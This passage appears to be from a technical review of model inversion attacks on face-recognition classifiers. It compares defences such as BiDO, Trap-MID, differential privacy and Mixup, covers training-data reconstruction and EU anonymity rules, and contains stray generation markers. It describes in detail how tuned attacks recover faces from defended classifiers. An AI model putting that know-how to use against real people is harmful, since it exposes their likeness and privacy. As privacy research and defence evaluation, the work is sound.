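Torp and colleagues measured dependence with the same measure that BiDO penalises and found that these defences didn't reduce it on most layers. After the first block of a ResNet-152, dependence was about 72 for the undefended classifier and 74 for BiDO. With a different setting, BiDO cut it to about 2, but attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent. Test accuracy also rose by a point, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a thirtyfold drop in dependence should have lowered attack accuracy if dependence were what made the classifier easy to invert.

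In a more drastic test, they deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels in every photograph before training. The classifier still reached 91 per cent test accuracy, and PPA reached 59 per cent, close to the 63 per cent for the classifier that stopped training early. At 224×224, the remaining 2.2 per cent is about 1,100 pixels, which can show much of a face, and the attacker's generator fills in the rest. The result undermines some mathematical guarantees that treat unseen pixels as perfectly safe, because they assume the attacker's guesses are unbiased, while a generator of realistic faces is biased by design.

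The classifier trained on shuffled names is weaker evidence. It memorised its training set and leaked almost nothing, but each of its classes mixed photographs of many people, so an attack had no single face to recover.

Other defences are meant to misdirect the attacker's search. Negative label smoothing, which Smith and colleagues later used in their attack, makes the classifier extremely confident, so the gradient is a poor guide to which changes would improve the likeness.

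In *Trap-MID* (2024), Liu and Chen defend a classifier with decoys. They choose a trigger pattern for each person and train the classifier to label any image containing that pattern as that person. An attacker's search for a high score should then find the pattern, which is easier to produce than the face. One version of the defence held GMI to 0.04 per cent attack accuracy, while the classifier's test accuracy was 83 per cent. When the attacker improved GMI with LOMMA, which changes the loss and adds distilled copies of the classifier, attack accuracy against the same version rose to 42 per cent, even though LOMMA wasn't designed to avoid decoys.

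### Differential privacy protects one record at a time

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a measured reduction. It requires that removing any one record hardly changes what training produces. For training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models $M$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. The usual method limits how much each photograph can influence each training step and adds random noise.

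When differential privacy is applied to a face classifier, a record is normally one photograph. CelebA has about 30 photographs of each person in the usual private set, so removing one leaves 29 of the same person. The guarantee is far weaker for all 30 together. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1, removing one photograph can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but removing 30 can change it by a factor of about ten trillion. A developer could treat all of a person's photographs as one record, but then the trained model would have to be almost the same without that person, which is hard to reconcile with recognising them.

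Zhang and colleagues found it too hard to train useful face classifiers with differential privacy, so they tested it on handwritten digits. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a very strict setting, GMI did better than a network that filled in the missing part of the image from public data alone. Tightening the privacy guarantee from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $0.1$ sometimes helped the attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network that can't learn from single images relies more on the features a class shares, which the attacker is trying to recover.

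A digit class isn't one person, so this test gives little evidence of how much noise would hide a face. Noisy training weakened BREP-MI in the *Robust Privacy* tests, so it can help in practice, but the guarantee for one photograph doesn't imply that it will.

### Features too faint to see

Torp and colleagues propose a different explanation for why MID, BiDO and TL-DMI work. Classifiers use some patterns that people can see, such as the shape of a jaw, and others too faint to notice that still help identify people in new photographs. Tiny changes to an image can erase or reverse the faint patterns, so a classifier that relies on them has low adversarial robustness. It should also be harder to invert, because an attack that recovers those patterns hasn't recovered a visible face.

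They tested robustness with a standard set of four attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limits were 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. All three are smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004. For ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, robustness and leakage fell together:

| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy after changes of up to 0.0005 | After changes of up to 0.0025 | PPA attack accuracy |
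|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 90% | 12% | 88% |
| BiDO | 93% | 85% | 12% | 78% |
| MID | 95% | 77% | 1% | 39% |
| TL-DMI | 91% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

They then fitted an equation to 18 classifiers, with and without these three defences, to predict attack accuracy $\mu$:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 R_{0.0025} + b_3 R_{0.0005} + b_4 R_{0.00001}$$

$A$ is ordinary test accuracy, and each $R$ is accuracy under changes of up to the size shown. The fit was close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952, where 1 would be perfect. Once the equation included robustness, adding test accuracy barely improved the fit.

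That last finding needs some care, because changes of 0.00001 are so small that accuracy under them is often nearly the same as ordinary accuracy. For the undefended ResNet-152, the two figures are 96.0 and 95.8 per cent. $R_{0.00001}$ can therefore capture much of the effect that $A$ would otherwise capture. The equation also has five coefficients estimated from only 18 classifiers, and it didn't fit defences that interfere with the attacker's gradient, such as negative label smoothing, RoLSS and Trap-MID.

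To test for a cause, Torp and colleagues devised anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which makes a classifier less robust on purpose. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y')\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the classifier's weights. The first term rewards predicting the correct label $y$ for an ordinary photograph $x$. The second term adds a tiny change $\delta$ that pushes the photograph towards another person, $y'$, and rewards predicting $y'$, whereas ordinary adversarial training would still reward predicting $y$.

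They trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub and assigned half of them at random to the extra term. PPA's attack accuracy was 84 per cent without the term and 6.5 per cent with it. This is good evidence that the term reduces leakage on that network and dataset, but weaker evidence that losing robustness always does. When *Confidently Wrong* repeated the method on a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, the classifier's accuracy under changes of 0.0005 fell from 84 per cent to zero, but attack accuracy fell only from 65 to 56 per cent.

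### The same classifiers, a better attack

A defence can lower attack accuracy because the classifier retains less information about the person's face, or because a particular search works poorly on that classifier. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by keeping the trained classifiers and the generator fixed and changing only PPA's loss and learning rate. They used cross-entropy, with or without negative smoothing, and the higher learning rate, as in their tests on undefended classifiers. The table gives attack accuracy on ResNet-152 classifiers for standard PPA and for the best of the three versions.

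| Training | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, best | CelebA, standard | CelebA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
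| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing had looked like one of the best defences, but it lost most of its advantage. The classifier defended with Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended classifier had appeared to leak under the standard attack. The classifiers hadn't changed, so they must already have contained this information.

The defences still have some value, though. The better attack also did better on the undefended classifier (96.9 per cent, up from 82.3), so its 69.2 per cent against negative label smoothing should be compared with 96.9. TL-DMI still halved attack accuracy on FaceScrub. On CelebA, negative label smoothing hardly weakened, while the classifier defended with MID leaked more than the undefended one. RoLSS looks strong on CelebA mainly because its classifier identified only 54 per cent of test photographs correctly.

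Earlier researchers had tried to test for this. According to Smith and colleagues, the negative label smoothing researchers tried cross-entropy and a higher learning rate separately, but not together, which is what worked. Liu and Chen had tested attackers who knew about the trapdoors. Neither set of tests found how much a simple change of settings could recover. The new results are also only a lower limit, because a better search might recover more from any of these classifiers, including AT-AT.

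Smith and colleagues then returned to the equation that predicts leakage from robustness. They fitted it to 16 classifiers that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and tested it on 32 others that used different defences or ordinary training techniques.

| Equation and measure of leakage | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the 32 other classifiers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Torp and colleagues' original coefficients, standard attack | 0.317 | 34 points |
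| New coefficients, standard attack | 0.598 | 28 points |
| New coefficients, best attack | 0.655 | 21 points |
| New coefficients, standard attack, adversarially trained evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| New coefficients, best attack, adversarially trained evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

They take the final figure of 0.740 as a sign that the trade-off between privacy and robustness is general, and that poor attacks had hidden it. The link does hold up well on defences that were not used in the fitting. But the largest single improvement, from 0.317 to 0.598, came from fitting the equation to a different set of classifiers, before any change to the attack or the evaluator. The better attack alone added only 0.057.

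The change of evaluator added more, but neither evaluator is ground truth. Eight of the 32 classifiers were also adversarially trained, which may raise their scores under the adversarially trained evaluator. A typical error of 16 points is too large to certify any one classifier as safe. The 32 classifiers come from only eight training methods, so they give less independent evidence than 32 classifiers trained by different methods would.

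### Confidence about strangers

*Confidently Wrong*, from November 2026, offers another explanation for why some of the same defences work, based on how confident the classifier is about strangers' faces. An undefended FaceScrub classifier gave these faces an average top score of 0.42. The average was 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with random erasing (which blanks out patches of the training photographs) and 0.90 with negative label smoothing. Across the paper's eight versions of each defence, which had similar test accuracy, attack accuracy fell as confidence about strangers rose, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

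The paper calls a classifier's confidence about strangers' faces "false certainty". A search starts from strangers' faces, so false certainty can cause premature saturation from the first steps.

The paper also ran its sharpening experiment in reverse, dividing a defended classifier's logits by larger and larger numbers to soften its scores. Average confidence about strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29 to 84 per cent. An attacker with the weights could do the same division in one line of code, so this defence is easy to undo. As with sharpening, PPA's standard loss ignores the division, so the gain must have come from a better choice of starting codes and final images, not from a restored gradient. False certainty did protect this classifier, but perhaps by making those choices worse rather than in the way the paper describes.

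Negative label smoothing also makes a face recogniser worse at rejecting strangers. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of known people, the undefended classifier accepted 19 per cent of strangers, while the classifier trained with negative label smoothing accepted 98 per cent. TL-DMI and Trap-MID raised confidence much less or not at all on FaceScrub, so overconfidence can't explain how every defence works.

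The paper's proposal is Input Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the classifier is trained on a blend of 70 per cent of one person and 30 per cent of another, with target scores of 0.7 and 0.3 for those two people. A setting called $\alpha$, which was 2.5 in the paper, determines how even the blends tend to be. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, PPA's attack accuracy fell from 86 to 11 per cent, while the classifier's test accuracy fell from 96.4 to 94.6 per cent. The classifier's confidence on people outside its training set fell to 0.27. Softening the labels without blending the photographs gave no protection, so the protection seems to come from the blending.

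However, *Confidently Wrong* tested Mixup only with PPA and PPDG-MI at their default settings. Smith and colleagues had already tried Mixup against their adapted attacks, and attack accuracy rose from 49 to 91 per cent on FaceScrub and from 26 to 67 per cent on CelebA. They used an $\alpha$ of 0.4, which usually produces a blend dominated by one photograph. Stronger blending may resist adapted attacks better, but tests with the default attacks can't show that it does.

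### Must a private classifier be fragile?

Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce leakage without reducing robustness, and suspect that better attacks would make the trade-off look even stronger. *Confidently Wrong* presents Mixup as sacrificing much less robustness than AT-AT. Under changes of up to 0.0005, Mixup lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, compared with 71 to 95 for AT-AT, and it reduced attack accuracy more than AT-AT did in all four settings.

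The loss of robustness depends on the size of the change. The paper doesn't calculate this loss for changes of 0.0025, because even undefended classifiers do badly there. But at that size the undefended DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub was still right 26 per cent of the time, and with Mixup it was never right. So Mixup makes classifiers more fragile, though far less than AT-AT does under the smaller changes.

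Adversarially trained classifiers are a problem for the claim that more robust classifiers leak more, because they are the most robust and so should leak the most. On FaceScrub, the standard evaluator found that the more strongly adversarially trained classifier leaked less than the undefended one, even under the best attack (63 per cent against 97). Under standard PPA, only the adversarially trained evaluator reverses that order, so for these classifiers the supposed trade-off depends on a disputed measurement.

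The equation can be tested on Mixup. With the accuracies that *Confidently Wrong* reports for Mixup on the FaceScrub ResNet-152, Smith and colleagues' coefficients predict an attack accuracy of 58 per cent for standard PPA, far above the 11 per cent observed, and 83 per cent for the best attack. If an attack adapted to that classifier came close to 83 per cent, Mixup's apparent privacy would mostly be due to a failure of the standard search. If attack accuracy stayed near 11 per cent after a serious effort to raise it, and people agreed that the recovered faces were wrong, Mixup would be a real exception to the trade-off.

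## What the recovered faces show and what they leave out

Attack accuracy doesn't show which parts of a recovered face match the real person. Every attack has to produce a complete image, but the classifier's output determines only some of it. The rest comes from the search method, the public images or chance.

### Where the parts of the picture come from

Pixel search is guided only by the classifier. It produces a blurred but recognisable portrait from softmax regression, a faint outline from a network with one hidden layer, and static from a deep network. Static is an obvious failure, but *Deep Models Under the GAN* warns of one that is harder to notice, in which the search ends on a prototype that has little to do with the real data and the attacker mistakes it for private information.

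Inverse networks produce smooth, front-facing faces because they average over public faces with similar scores. Yang and colleagues believe that the public images supply the generic parts, such as the eyes, nose and edge of the face. The classifier has to supply whatever distinguishes the target from other people, and little of that seems to survive. When *Prediction Exposes Your Face* re-tested their inverse network on three CelebA classifiers, attack accuracy was between 4 and 11 per cent. It reached 42 per cent on a classifier trained on PubFig83, which has only 83 people.

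Generators produce sharp faces with detailed skin, separate strands of hair and a believable background. Most of that detail can't have come from the classifier. If changing the wall behind the head leaves the target's score unchanged, the search won't correct the wall. Hair may come from both, since the classifier may respond to its colour while the generator supplies the rest.

A powerful generator isn't enough to produce a likeness. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* also attached StyleGAN to Yang and colleagues' method, and accuracy on a VGG16 fell from 7.5 to 0.5 per cent. The better attacks do more than copy a public photograph. Chen and colleagues compared their reconstructions with the public photographs most similar to each target and concluded that the attack had made new faces. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but the generator could still have copied a hairstyle or a skin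 texture.

### A likeness, a trait or a photograph

A recovered face could look like the person, reveal a trait the attacker didn't know, or reproduce a training photograph. The evidence for likeness is the strongest. People matched faces from MI-Face and MIRROR to the right person far more often than chance. However, Gemini rejected most of the faces from some attacks that had scored above 90 per cent.

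*DiffMI*, which rebuilds faces from stored templates, gives similar results. Participants judged 71.5 per cent of its reconstructions to show the same person as the target photograph, and they picked the right person from three candidates about 81 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report how often they accepted a wrong face.

The evidence on traits is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues used a trait classifier to check whether reconstructions had the right traits. The last column of this table gives the score for always choosing the more common answer, based on CelebA's labels for the whole collection.

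| Trait | GMI | KEDMI | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 94% | 58% |
| Wearing lipstick | 57% | 74% | 53% |
| Heavy make-up | 61% | 72% | 61% |
| No beard | 84% | 90% | 83% |
| Young | 72% | 82% | 77% |
| Glasses | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Big nose | 73% | 78% | 77% |
| Blond hair | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Arched eyebrows | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Moustache | 90% | 93% | 96% |

The 1,000 private people may differ somewhat from the whole collection, so small gaps mean little. KEDMI clearly recovers sex, though an attacker who starts with a name may already know it. Its other large gains are for lipstick, make-up and beards, which depend heavily on sex, so those gains may simply follow from recovering sex. It does only slightly better than guessing on age and glasses, and no better than guessing on blond hair.

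*Prediction Exposes Your Face* checked 40 traits for four attacks, counting only reconstructions that the evaluator accepted as the target. The attacks got 70 to 73 per cent of the traits right on average, but only 37 to 44 per cent for big lips and 44 to 55 per cent for heavy make-up. The scoring is partly responsible, because it pools the traits from all of a person's photographs. Somebody who wore heavy make-up in one photograph apparently counts as wearing it, and a single reconstruction can't match every photograph.

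Neither paper gives a figure for skin tone or tests whether an attacker could tell a recovered trait from an invented one. One way to tell might be to attack the same classifier with several generators trained on different public images. A feature that appeared every time would be more likely to come from the classifier, although all the generators could share a bias.

For deep face classifiers, there is no comparable evidence that inversion reproduces a training photograph. In a table of 19 attacks, Zhou and colleagues describe the result of all but two as a representative of the class or identity. The other two are inverse networks that rebuild a photograph submitted to the classifier, which need not be a training photograph.

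### The class-average objection

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, objected that inversion recovers something like the average of a class, not a record from the training set. It also can't show whether a given record was in that set, because it works the same way on records the model was not trained on. In the warfarin study, for example, the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the training data.

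To illustrate this, they inverted a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes contain many different aeroplanes, cats or trucks, and the results showed no recognisable object. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the objection, except in cases of extreme overfitting, where the training sample is the entire class.

The CIFAR-10 test is out of date, because Yin and colleagues later produced convincing CIFAR-10 images by matching stored feature statistics. But those images weren't training photographs, so the main objection still holds.

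A search on confidence scores leaves out whatever all the faces share, so the result is closer to a caricature, and "average" describes it only loosely. A generator then turns the caricature back into an ordinary face.

The usual reply is that an average can identify somebody if the whole class is one person. Shokri and colleagues accept this for face recognition, where they say a human can recognise the person. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018) defines the attacker's goal as the average of a person's images. It repeats the 2015 attack on 40 people and describes them as easy to identify from the results. *DiffMI* goes further and argues that any image that passes as the same individual is a privacy breach, even if the details differ from every real photograph.

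The two sides are mostly concerned with different harms. Shokri and colleagues ask what someone risks by letting a developer train on a particular record, and a class average is little evidence of that risk. But a good likeness could harm someone who has kept their face off the internet, whether or not it matches a photograph. The benchmarks can't show how serious this harm is, because they mostly use celebrities, whose faces an attacker could find with an image search.

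### Other photographs of the same person

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether an attack would recover the same faces from a classifier trained on different photographs of the same people. They could divide each person's photographs into two sets, train a classifier on each set, and attack both with the same generator and starting codes. If the attack recovers only the person's general appearance, each recovered face should match both sets equally well. A closer match to the set used to train the attacked classifier would mean that something about those particular photographs had leaked.

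The 2015 study offers partial evidence, because workers recognised people from photographs that the classifier hadn't trained on. *DiffMI* measured the difference for templates, each made from one photograph. For templates from ArcFace, face recognisers matched 98.6 per cent of the reconstructions to the source photograph and 94.7 per cent to other photographs of the same person. For FaceNet, the figures were 90.3 and 74.5 per cent. The reconstructions therefore captured some features specific to the source photograph.

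If two softmax regression models are trained on different sets of photographs of the same person, and the person wears glasses in only one set, the recovered faces will differ because each model's weights are a sum of its training photographs. Faces recovered from deep networks may well differ in a similar way for any feature that reliably distinguishes the person in the training data. An attacker could then learn how someone looked when the photographs were taken, including a haircut or make-up they no longer wear.

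Variety among the recovered faces is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could come from the generator, though Chen and colleagues see it as a sign that KEDMI has learned the range of images that belong to one identity. If a man is clean-shaven in every training photograph, a bearded reconstruction shows only that the classifier still identifies him with a beard. A useful test would compare how often each trait appears in the reconstructions and in the private photographs. If someone wears glasses in three of 30 photographs, about a tenth of that person's recovered faces should have them.

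### Uneven recovery

The faces of people who are poorly represented in public images should be harder to recover, because a generator seldom produces faces like theirs. This may be why, in Li and colleagues' tests, most of the people one large classifier was trained to recognise had no match among the generated faces, but the paper doesn't break the results down by age, sex or skin tone.

*DiffMI* did compare groups, using a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection with known imbalances in age and race. Its reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person 94.7 per cent of the time for all 100 people in the test, 93.6 per cent for a subset of racial minorities and 96.6 per cent for older people. The paper concludes that the imbalance had a limited effect. However, each subset had only 20 people, so a failure on one person could change the result by five points.

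Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel concluded from a few failures that age and skin tone matter, but they reconstructed faces from templates, so their result may not apply to classifiers. A template describes one photograph in hundreds of numbers, while a class score leaves more for the generator to fill in.

Attacks on other kinds of data can also be more accurate for some groups than for others, and they are sometimes more accurate for a minority. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attack that inferred missing personal details from a model trained on tabular records. Among racial groups, the attack was most accurate for Black people, at 78.2 per cent.

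We still lack reliable attack accuracies for face classifiers by age, sex and skin tone. Researchers would also need to report how well the evaluator recognises real photographs from each group, because an evaluator that is bad at recognising older women, for example, could make them look safer from attack than they are. Even when an attack does fail, it can cause harm, because the attacker may end up with a stranger's face attached to the target's name.

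### Recovering actual training images

Some attacks recover actual training images, but from much simpler networks. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues trained small networks on 500 images each to tell odd digits from even ones or animals from vehicles. They then searched for the whole training set at once, using little more than the weights.

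Their method relies on a theorem about where gradient descent ends up. After long training, the weights $\theta$ of such a network approximately satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's single output, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of training image $x_i$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much that image contributes. Only the images closest to the boundary between the classes have a $\lambda_i$ above zero, so the attack is unlikely to recover the others. It starts from random images and adjusts both the images and their $\lambda_i$ values until the sum matches the known weights.

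Softmax regression has a similar formula, but there the photographs add up to one composite that an attacker can't separate. In a network with hidden layers, different images activate different units and so affect different weights. The network for animals and vehicles had about four million weights, which give one equation each for the roughly 1.5 million pixel values in 500 small colour images.

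Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of images that were slightly noisy but very close to the originals. In a test with 20 points on a circle, their method found all 20, while an ordinary search for inputs that score highly for a class found seven. On digits and photographs, the ordinary search gave only noisy or blurred class representatives.

Haim and colleagues ran the attack 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidates for each network, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker without those images would need another way to tell the good candidates from the noise.

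The networks also had only fully connected layers, in which each pixel has its own weights. Suhail and Sethi explain that convolutional layers make reconstruction harder because they reuse the same weights across the image. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes over the data and got much better results when the first layer started with very small weights.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the need for the unusual starting weights. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applied it to classifiers built on pre-trained networks and suggests larger training sets or smaller models as protection. *ImpMIA* (2025) still describes all these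 attacks as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to fully connected networks.

A typical face classifier is far outside that range. The usual private set from CelebA contains 30,000 photographs, or about 369 million pixel values at 64×64, while a ResNet-152 has roughly 60 million weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for a simplified kind of network, approximate recovery becomes possible once the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of values to recover. By that standard the ResNet-152 looks too small. But if an attacker described each face with StyleGAN's 512 numbers, there would be only about 15 million unknowns, so the number of weights alone doesn't rule out a future attack.

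Having enough equations doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that false training sets can satisfy the conditions just as well as the real one. In a two-layer network, if two training images have the same label and activate the same units, a weighted average of them can take their place, so even this attack can return an average.

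An image with a pixel value of 0.5 can also be split into two images with values of 0.3 and 0.7, each with half the original coefficient, as long as both activate the same units. If the training images don't span the whole space of possible images, the false sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one. An attacker therefore needs some prior knowledge, such as the range of pixel values.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved the reconstructions, but Refael and colleagues argue that networks become harder to attack as training brings them closer to the theoretical end point.

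The quality of the reconstructions also depends on the training algorithm. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared three algorithms on networks trained with 500 digits or CIFAR-10 images. Reconstructions were closest to the originals for Muon, coarser for standard gradient descent and largely unrecognisable for Adam. In their analysis, Adam's weights approach a condition that depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, which carries too little information about the images. The paper offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and Muon's lead over gradient descent disappeared in some settings.

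### Whether such a model counts as anonymous

European data-protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to argue that a trained model contains no personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, must be insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. The Board lists model inversion among the attacks that developers should test for. It also notes that a model may retain information from the original data in a different form, so a model probably wouldn't count as anonymous just because it contains no exact training photograph. Hamburg's authority had argued in July 2024 that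 large language models don't store personal data, partly because they break text into small fragments. That reasoning is hard to apply to a classifier with a separate class for each person. National authorities decide case by case, and a developer who relied on low attack accuracy would have to show that the attack was strong.
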